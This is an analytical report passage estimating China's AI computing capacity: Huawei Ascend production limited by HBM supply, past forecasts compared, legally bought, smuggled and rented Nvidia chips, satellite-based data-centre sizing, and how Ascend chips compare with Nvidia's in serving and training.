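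The 910C row depends on what is left of the stockpile. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes each. It then subtracts about 122 million gigabytes for the chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, allowing for packages that failed. The remainder is enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. This estimate is sensitive to Huawei's assumed share of the stacks, and at 70% it falls to about 150,000.

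Smuggled memory supplies the other 150,000. Epoch AI assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. It estimated the amount by counting any unusual jump in revenue at CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products, as smuggled HBM at $15 a gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues, who had exposed the two companies' role, believed by September 2025 that this route had closed. Wang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM through third countries.

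Huawei cannot use the same memory in all its chips. The 950DT has four places for memory stacks, and the version that Epoch AI assumes needs a 24-gigabyte stack in each. The stockpiled stacks hold only 16 gigabytes and are too slow for the 950DT, so Huawei can use them only in older 910Cs.

The 240,000 chips with domestic HBM matter most for later years, and the figure can be roughly rebuilt in five steps:

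1. CXMT ends 2026 running 30,000 HBM wafers a month, which would be 360,000 wafers over a full year.
2. It reaches that rate only at the end of the year, and Epoch AI allows five months to turn a wafer into part of a finished chip. These two corrections cut output by a factor of four, leaving about 90,000 wafers.
3. Huawei gets 75% of them, or 67,500. The smaller firm XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and supplies only Huawei, which adds 9,000.
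4. Assume that a wafer holds about 500 memory dies and that 25% end up in a working stack. The 76,500 wafers then give 9.6 million dies, or 1.2 million stacks of eight.
5. At four stacks a chip, that is enough for 300,000 chips, and an 80% packaging yield leaves 240,000.

The exact match with Epoch AI's figure is partly luck, because 500 is a round guess and the 25% memory yield comes from Wang and colleagues. The result changes in proportion to each input, so raising that yield to 35%, for example, would add almost 100,000 chips.

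Patel and colleagues used a similar calculation and got the total for 2026 badly wrong. In September 2025 they predicted that, without more smuggled HBM, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. They expected CXMT to produce about two million stacks, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Their estimate of domestic supply was reasonable. Epoch AI estimates slightly fewer stacks but a similar number of chips, because the 950DT uses half as many stacks as the 910C.

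Patel and colleagues had considered that Huawei might turn to slower memory, but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them on a large scale. Huawei designed a chip around memory that CXMT could already make in quantity, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered Ascends anyway. The foreign stockpile also lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. A bottleneck estimate assumes that the product stays the same, but a company short of one part has every reason to design around it. Huang's argument about adaptation is strongest here, though it may be weaker when chips are measured by useful work, because the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

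### The projection to 2028

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under a million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, about 1% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make. The estimate uses the 55,000 and 100,000 wafers a month from SemiAnalysis. It assumes that memory yields improve and that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it.

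A million H100e is only slightly more than Huawei's total for 2026 from all four sources. Computing power from chips with domestic HBM would grow roughly eightfold, but the increase would mostly replace the stockpile and the chips with slower memory, which the projection leaves out. Output could fall in 2027. Applying the five steps above to that year, with the 2026 yield and chip design, gives a little under a million 950DTs, or about half a million H100e. Huawei would have to make another 750,000 chips with slower memory to match its 2026 total.

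Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's total computing power into two factors, memory supply and computing per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China's factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, so the total gap is nearly 200 times. In 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much HBM, but its chips do nine times as much computing per gigabyte, so the gap is about 100 times. China's growing memory supply therefore narrows the gap less than it would if Huawei's chips kept pace in computing per gigabyte. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

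The wafer allocation is probably the most uncertain assumption, since a government can change it by decree. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have a total capacity of about 500,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, so HBM gets about a fifth of them in the forecast. If Beijing ordered CXMT to raise that share to half, and CXMT could get the tools and maintain its yields, Huawei's output would rise to about 2.5 million H100e. That would be a large gain for Chinese developers, but only about 2.5% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's own optimistic case extends to 2030 and assumes that China's memory industry will then start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

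Epoch AI assumes that memory will remain the limit through 2028, and says its figures are upper bounds on output from domestic HBM if packaging or logic runs short first. Packaging may be the bigger concern, because SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density. Most of the performance gains Huawei plans by 2028 therefore have to come from putting more silicon in each package, so each packaging failure would waste more silicon.

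Huawei's latest announcement could push the total the other way. In September 2026 the company said it would launch the Ascend 960DT, the training version, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

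An earlier launch does not increase the supply of HBM. The split into two versions may matter more. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap through 2029 that the company would keep using slower memory, but the 950PR was the version without HBM. If the 960PR also lacks HBM, a projection based only on HBM will miss a large part of Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028.

### How the estimates for 2025 turned out

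Forecasts for 2025 can test these methods now that the year is over. The lowest came from the US government. On 12 June 2025, Kessler, the Commerce official, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reported the figure as a ceiling. The Wire China attributes the same number to Lutnick's testimony that month.

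*Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report published in Gulf News that autumn, relied on people familiar with Huawei's plans. They counted dies as well as chips, and their totals included dies in inventory.

| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | 200,000 | Ascend chips that Huawei could make |
| Blablová and Rahman | 400,000 | Huawei's reported target for the 910B and 910C |
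| Mizuho, in TechNode | 700,000 | Shipments of all 910 models |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Chips with SMIC or TSMC dies, 653,000 of them 910Cs |
| Huawei's plans, in Gulf News | Up to 1 million dies | Includes inventory; about 300,000 finished 910Cs |
| JP Morgan, in 3DTested | 600,000–650,000 dies | Dies from Chinese factories only |
| Nvidia, in The Wire China | 1 million | Chips sold |
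| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Chips produced |

Kessler's figure is a quarter of Patel and colleagues', but much of the difference comes from definitions. Patel and colleagues count 653,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, and 152,000 other chips, mostly 910Bs with one die each. Together these need about 1.46 million dies. If JP Morgan is right, Chinese factories made fewer than half of those dies, enough for a little over 300,000 910Cs. By that estimate, Kessler's figure was too low by a factor of about 1.5. The die bank accounts for a further factor of about 2.3, and the rest comes from counting each single-die 910B as a whole chip.

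Timing may explain part of even the factor of 1.5. JP Morgan counted dies at the wafer stage, before packaging, so many of those SMIC made late in 2025 would have become chips only in 2026. Kessler may have been about right on how many chips Huawei could finish in 2025 using dies made in China. But lawmakers at the hearing were worried that China was gaining ground, and a chip with a Taiwanese die helps China just as much. Anyone who took 200,000 as the number of new Huawei chips reaching Chinese developers would have underestimated it by a factor of three or four.

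Estimates of SMIC's output differ in ways that definitions cannot explain. In one passage, Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's 2025 output of dies was enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. In another, they say that all the available dies, including TSMC's, would have supported 1.175 million chips if Huawei had had enough memory. These estimates cannot both be right, and the first is more than three times JP Morgan's figure for Chinese factories. The disagreement hardly affected the forecasts for 2025, because memory and the die bank determined how many chips Huawei finished. It will matter more if memory stops being the limit.

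Nvidia's figure of one million was about 25% above Epoch AI's later figure. The same Nvidia report put Huawei's 2024 sales at between 200,000 and 450,000 chips. For 2024, Blablová and Rahman cited 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, and Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 Ascend chips of all kinds. Well after the end of that year, published figures still differed by a factor of two and a half.

The close agreement between 805,000 and 800,000 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI explains in its chip sales methodology that it combines outside analysts' estimates to get Huawei's volumes. Its 800,000 figure therefore cannot independently confirm those estimates, which probably include those of Patel and colleagues.

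Huawei's revenue gives a more independent check. The $7.5 billion that Tom's Hardware reported for 2025 comes to about $9,400 per chip if spread over 800,000 chips, but Blablová and Rahman put the price of the older and weaker 910B at about $16,000. At that price, the revenue would cover only about 470,000 chips. Huawei's own cloud business accounts for some of the difference, since Bloomberg reported that the company set aside about 100,000 of its 300,000 910Cs for itself and possibly some state-linked projects. Discounts and chips delivered too late to count as 2025 sales could account for more. The 2026 figures have the same problem, since the expected $12 billion spread over 1.5 million chips is $8,000 each.

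This does not refute the estimate of 800,000, since nobody outside Huawei knows how many chips it kept or what customers paid. But if the estimate is wrong, it is probably too high.

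## Computing obtained from abroad

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese-made chips supply only about a third of the computing power that Chinese developers can use. In the spring of 2026, the analyst Aqib Zakaria added up every source he could identify and reached a total of about 2.8 million H100e. Most of the other two-thirds consists of American chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled in or rented in data centres abroad.

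| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Indictments, press investigations, simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports, estimates of Huawei's sales |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Tender documents, press reports, simulation |
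| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

China has built up this stock since 2020. Chips last for years, so a country can keep using earlier purchases for a while after its supply shrinks. Zakaria did not subtract chips that have burned out, which makes his total a little high. Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in the Chinese-made row, many of them using Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, so China depended on foreign suppliers even more than the table suggests.

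### Legal purchases and the H200

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because Nvidia reports its revenue. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sold to China from the country's share of that revenue. For example, China accounted for 19% of data-centre sales while the H800 was available. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips, to comply with the 2022 rules. Zakaria relied on Epoch AI's figures and is least sure about the older A100, because Nvidia sold it all over the world and China's share is partly a guess.

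Chinese companies legally bought almost two million American AI chips. About 1.5 million of them were H20s, but these provide less than half of the computing power because an H20 has only about 15% of the H200's peak arithmetic speed. Zakaria notes that the H20 has fast memory and may serve users better than an H100, so counting in H100e undervalues H20s for running models.

Nvidia's H200 was supposed to revive legal chip sales to China in 2026, but the newsletter AI Central reported that Chinese customs officers had received orders to block it. In April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China.

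Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for its third quarter. At $20,000 to $30,000 a chip, those sales added about 100,000 H100e, not counting any chips Nvidia delivered in the few weeks before it stopped shipping in November. Both governments have to allow a sale, and in 2026 it was often Beijing that refused.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists allegations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, up to the end of 2025. Two cases make up almost 90% of that computing power. In one, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal, and about 111,000 H100e.

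Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Megaspeed denies that its chips reached China, as Croucher (2026) reported in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

Epoch AI then has to estimate how much smuggling nobody has discovered. Its middle assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged total really reached China, the total smuggled is 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and less than 190,000 at 80%. These results span nearly the whole range that Epoch AI gets from this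 method, 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000.

As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the number of dealers in China's grey market and multiplied it by the volume each handles, which gave a median of 700,000 H100e. Combining the two methods produced a final estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025.

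Zakaria's 452,000 is fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate, but the two share some evidence. He started from a 2024 estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from the same work. The estimates differ mainly in the type of chip. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, which count as about 2.5 H100e each, while Zakaria assumes more H100s. The Supermicro indictment alone led him to raise his estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

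Evidence from 2026 suggests a larger total. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) said in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An Nvidia server draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 and 1.8 for each B200. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to about 1.2 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, and 2.1 million if they were all B200s.

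Nanos and colleagues support their claim with trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. They explain that much of the difference arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. The category also includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. Prices are better evidence, because servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary machine costs.

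They put the value of these shipments at no less than about $11 billion in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight B200s, that would be 27,500 servers, or about 550,000 H100e. Adding this to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives 1.2 million, which matches the low end of the 1.5-gigawatt figure. The two sources can therefore both be right, provided that smuggling grew again in 2026. Epoch AI had thought it might fall because the authorities had broken up several large operations. But the calculation probably overestimates the computing power, because it treats every server in the $11 billion as an AI server, and SemiAnalysis has not published most of the data behind its total.

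### Rented computing

The largest item in Zakaria's table, computing rented abroad, has the least direct evidence behind it. He listed the data centres abroad that Chinese companies are known to use, gave each a range of possible sizes, and applied a multiplier to account for any he had not found. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. Many of these sites have Nvidia's newest chips, so renting can add more computing power than all the chips China has bought legally.

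Until recently, renting was mostly legal, and nobody had to report it. In August 2026, a US agency was still trying to map how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). A post from May, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100e were available to rent, but could not estimate the share used by Chinese customers. Each percentage point of that share would equal 90,000 H100e, about as much as all the H200s Nvidia delivered in 2026.

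Zakaria doubted that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected, probably correctly, in a comment on the article that this delay should not prevent training. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside one site, and the developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and collect results. The reader thought China's rules against sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

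The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast in October that rented computing would grow from about one million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The forecast predates the BIS rule on rented computing, which also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American buyers, according to Morrison Foerster. A few days after the rule, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its blacklist.

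The rule already seems to be having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. The forecast of 2.8 million now looks too high, though it could prove realistic if Washington grants licences generously.

In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027, the United States has seven times as much computing power as China under a permissive policy and 12 times as much under a strict one. If the American total is the same in both cases, strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 40% less computing power than the permissive policy would. Under the permissive policy, Rhodium Group expects the American lead to shrink to between three and five times by 2030, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

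### Comparing the totals

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino tested Zakaria's total by working out how much computing Chinese AI services need. He estimated that serving users and training models took at least 558,000 H100e. Assuming that China uses about 20% of its whole stock at any time, he got a total of 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 20% came from conversations and commonly proposed figures. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 15% it would be 3.7 million. The minimum of 558,000 is more reliable, but it is only a fifth of the total.

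Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cited data from a government-backed conference that put China's AI computing at 788 exaflops in June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. An H100 performs about a thousandth of that, so 788 exaflops is about 800,000 H100e. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a speech by a Chinese official that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100e if the official also meant 16-bit arithmetic.

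That is close to the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria counted inside China. But it would mean the official total had doubled in six months, while the market researcher IDC had projected only 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year. The two official figures probably cover different sets of machines.

The Institute for Progress put China's total in October 2026 at 4.6 million H100e and expected 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it from American-designed chips. Its figure for rented computing is about the same as Zakaria's, so nearly all the growth since his estimate would have to be inside China, where the stock would have doubled from 1.8 million to 3.6 million. Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026 covers only half that increase. Other Chinese chipmakers, H200s and smuggling would have to supply the rest, unless the two organisations counted older chips differently.

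Forecasts of the computing China would acquire in 2026 show how hard it is to predict the amount from each source. The online publication The Substrate forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents, a unit like H100e but based on Nvidia's B300, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. It expected licensed H200s to make up 60% of the total and Ascends made in China 25%. The table converts this forecast to H100e and compares it with current estimates.

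| Source in 2026 | The Substrate's forecast (H100e) | Current estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | About 100,000 |
| Ascends made in China | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 120,000 | Up to 550,000 |
| Total | 800,000 | 1 to 1.5 million |

The Substrate forecast far too many H200s and too few Ascends, but the errors partly cancelled out, so its total was more accurate than its forecast for either chip. Like Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, it predicted that a shortage of HBM would hold Huawei back. Its forecast was much higher when measured by memory bandwidth, at about 670,000 B300-equivalents (90% range 300,000 to 1.2 million), because H200s and Ascends are closer to the B300 in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed.

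Rented chips also help explain why published ratios of American to Chinese computing vary so much. Tao cited Epoch AI's shares of 70% for the United States and 15% for China, or about five to one. Parrack (2026) used nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and the Institute for Progress put the American advantage in computing for training at about 16 to one. Zakaria's 2.8 million H100e for China is part of a world total of about 20 million. If the United States can use everything else, the ratio is about six to one, but it rises to ten to one if the million rented chips count toward their owners instead of their Chinese users. A forecaster who takes a ratio from one source and a growth rate from another can easily count those chips twice or leave them out.

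### Checking a count by satellite

Large data centres are hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on and around a building gives a rough measure of the computing inside. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used this to estimate the size of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. With the building-by-building record in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, their calculation can be followed step by step:

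1. Satellite images show three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers, and AI servers need a great deal of cooling, so Epoch AI leaves it out.
2. The type, size and number of cooling units on the four finished buildings in the other zones suggest that they could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
3. Reports say that about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied, which reduces this to about 216 megawatts.
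4. Three of the four buildings appear to be running, and they account for 170 megawatts. At one, water vapour was rising from a cooling tower. At others, the fans had coloured ghost images, which appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades have moved in between.
5. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e.

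The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye also checked that Huawei had made enough chips. It had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March, and the campus would need about 11% of them. The estimate is therefore possible, but a much larger or smaller one would also have passed this check.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has roughly 1.1 million H100e of computing power. That is about 14 times as much as Horinger has, and more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a building designed for Ascend 950 chips should open.

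Converting megawatts to H100e is the least certain step, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside. If the three buildings held Nvidia B200s, 170 megawatts would support about 235,000 H100e, nearly three times the estimate. The assumption about which chips are at Horinger is well supported, since Huawei owns the site and its documents describe its own servers there. A data centre where a Chinese cloud company runs a mixture of Ascends, H20s and smuggled chips would be much harder to assess.

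Most of China's computing is probably in places that this method would not find. Horinger holds about 3% of Zakaria's total, and the 1.8 million H100e he counts inside China would fill 22 sites of its size. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two others likely to match it, in Ulanqab and Wuhu. The rest must be spread over smaller sites, or over buildings where AI servers share space with ordinary ones. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 smuggled chips at a time. An order of 300 B200s would draw only about half a megawatt, too little to stand out in a satellite image.

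Satellite images can show how much power a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, could use, but not whether its customers are Chinese, American or both. Zakaria asked the four main American cloud providers what share of their computing served companies based in China, and none of them would tell him.

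## How much work an unfamiliar chip does

A count in H100e leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software, and some jobs depend on these far more than others. The same Ascend chip can therefore do half the work of an Nvidia chip when answering users' questions, but a fifth or less when training a new model.

### Several exchange rates for one pair of chips

Epoch AI compares the Ascend 950DT with the B300, a chip that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for the B300. In the table, the B300's 16-bit speed comes from Blablová and Rahman, and the 950DT's is half its eight-bit speed.

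| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit arithmetic (quadrillion operations a second) | 2 | 13.5 | 6.75 times |
| 16-bit arithmetic (quadrillion operations a second) | about 0.5 | 2.5 | about 5 times |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| Four-bit arithmetic per dollar (trillion operations a second) | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.4 times |
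| Memory bandwidth per dollar (gigabytes a second) | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

Even the gap in arithmetic speed depends on the number format. Switching from 16-bit to four-bit numbers speeds up the B300 by a factor of 5.4 but the 950DT by a factor of only four. Nvidia's lead therefore grows when developers use shorter numbers, as DeepSeek does in parts of its V4 model.

To see which ratio suits which job, suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters for every token (a word or part of a word) and stores each in one byte. A 950DT needs 12.5 milliseconds to read those 50 gigabytes from memory. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 100 billion in total, which the chip can do in 0.1 milliseconds at its eight-bit peak.

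| Job | Reading parameters | Arithmetic | Suitable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a 4,000-token prompt | 12.5 ms | 400 ms | Arithmetic: 5 to 7 |
| Write one token for one user | 12.5 ms | 0.1 ms | Memory bandwidth: 2 |
| Write one token for each of 100 users | 12.5 ms, plus each user's stored conversation | 10 ms | Between 2 and 5 |
| Train on 4,000 tokens | At least 12.5 ms | 1,200 ms | Arithmetic, plus the network: 5 or more |

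The chip loads the parameters once for a whole prompt but again for every token it generates, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle when it generates text for one user. Serving many users at once shares each load among them, but the chip must also read the KV cache, which holds the stored results of each conversation so far. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because it involves calculating how every parameter should change as well as running the model.

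The 950PR's memory is slower, at 1.6 terabytes a second, so by the same calculation loading the parameters takes 31 milliseconds. That matters little when the chip is processing a prompt, which takes 400 milliseconds of arithmetic. When generating text for a single user, the 950PR would be two and a half times slower than the 950DT.

The ratios per dollar are useful to a company choosing between chips it can buy, but they depend heavily on Epoch AI's guess at the 950DT's price. If it cost $10,000, Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per dollar would shrink to 1.7 times and Huawei would offer twice as much bandwidth per dollar. The ratio per chip matters more for forecasting what a whole country can do, because Chinese developers cannot buy chips that Huawei lacks the memory to make, however much they spend.

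According to a leaked transcript of a July 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, used a single rate of four to one, saying that the company's allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators was equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, found that rate reasonable for serving users but far too generous to Huawei for training. By Cunningham's rates, matching one GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72, takes about two Huawei accelerators for memory, three to five for arithmetic and serving, and eight to ten for training. The serving and training rates come largely from Cunningham's own engineering model, so they need checking against measurements.

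### Joining weak chips together

The Ascend 910C has about 30% of the arithmetic speed and 40% of the memory bandwidth of the B200 chips in Nvidia's GB200 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. But Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins more than five times as many chips as the rack, so the system has about 1.7 times the arithmetic speed, 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory. It draws about four times as much power, so it does less than half as much arithmetic per watt.

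Large systems particularly suit mixture-of-experts models, which DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei all build. These models divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Zuo, Lin and colleagues at Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow spread the experts of DeepSeek's R1 model over 160 chips, with one expert on each of the 320 dies. Each die then has little to reread, and the dies together supply a great deal of memory bandwidth. The drawback is traffic between dies, because each token has to travel to the dies that hold its experts and the results have to come back, repeatedly, as the token passes through the model.

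Zuo and colleagues measured that traffic across 256 dies. Sending tokens out took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 on a cluster of Nvidia H800s, and collecting the results took 149, compared with 360. The H800 is a weak comparison, though, because its links were deliberately slowed. On Huawei's network, each die's sending speed fell by about a quarter as the test grew from eight dies to 256. In another Huawei test, of a DeepSeek model on 144 chips, this exchange took up about 36% of the time needed to produce a token, partly because faster dies had to wait for slower ones, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

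Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins up to 8,192 chips. The sizes are not directly comparable because Huawei made a trade-off to reach that number.

| System | Chips | Link speed per chip | Can all chips send at full speed at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72, Blackwell generation | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | No |
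| Nvidia NVL72, Rubin generation | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Yes |

The SuperPoD's network is hierarchical, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full system. Chips in the same rack have short, strong connections, but a message to another pod passes through switches shared with thousands of other chips. A chip can send data into the network at one terabyte a second, but data for a distant chip may arrive much more slowly. Epoch AI points out that Huawei does not publish the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how close the SuperPoD comes to working as one machine.

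How much this matters depends on the job. Serving a model the size of R1 would fit the hierarchy well. If one copy takes 160 chips, as in Zuo and colleagues' test, a pod can hold six copies, and none of them needs to exchange tokens with another pod. The messages between experts are also tiny. Huawei says 96% of them are two bytes long, so the number of messages a chip can handle each second matters more than the bandwidth of its links. Training one model on all 8,192 chips is harder, because the whole cluster has to keep exchanging updates, some of which cross between pods. Good software can keep the heaviest traffic local, but it has to be written for each kind of model.

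Nvidia faces a similar problem when a job needs more than one rack, because data moves between racks at 100 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with 900 within a rack. But its chips are more powerful, so fewer jobs need more than one rack.

A cluster with more chips also breaks down more often. Matching the 16-bit arithmetic of 10,000 B300s takes about 50,000 950DTs, so if both kinds of chip fail equally often, the Huawei cluster will have about five times as many failures. In training, a single failed chip can stop thousands of others. Huawei has reported cutting daily training failures by 70%, but Cunningham notes that it did not give the starting figure.

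### Utilisation and software

The speed that a developer gets from a chip on an actual job is its realised performance:

realised performance = peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job uses. For training, developers usually report model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the arithmetic the model strictly requires divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time.

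Epoch AI expects Ascends to do worse in practice than H100e suggests, because Huawei's CANN software is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. That is a good reason to lower estimates for Huawei's chips, but their memory bandwidth has the opposite effect. A 950DT has about two and a half times as much memory bandwidth per unit of 16-bit arithmetic as a B300, so it should spend less time waiting for data. With equally good software, an Ascend ought to have higher utilisation than an Nvidia chip. Whether H100e overstates or understates Huawei's chips depends on which effect is larger, and that can change with each job and software release.

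AMD's experience with DeepSeek's V4 shows how much software matters. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks the model's performance on several chips from the day of its release in April. At first, AMD's MI355X produced only one or two tokens per second per user. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had raised its throughput more than a hundredfold, largely by replacing generic code with code written for the chip. Even Nvidia's older B200, which worked well from the start, became about 1.7 times as productive by early June. The hardware stayed the same, so a test of an unfamiliar chip in its first week reveals very little about its performance in the second month.

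In 2025 Huawei was in AMD's position or worse. Developers often described CANN as unstable and badly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and others to help them move their programs to it. Only CUDA could run DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models properly on the day they were released. Shan and colleagues found that both CUDA and CANN could do so with V4. Huawei had published an optimisation guide for the model, and DeepSeek had served part of its own traffic on Ascends from the day of release.

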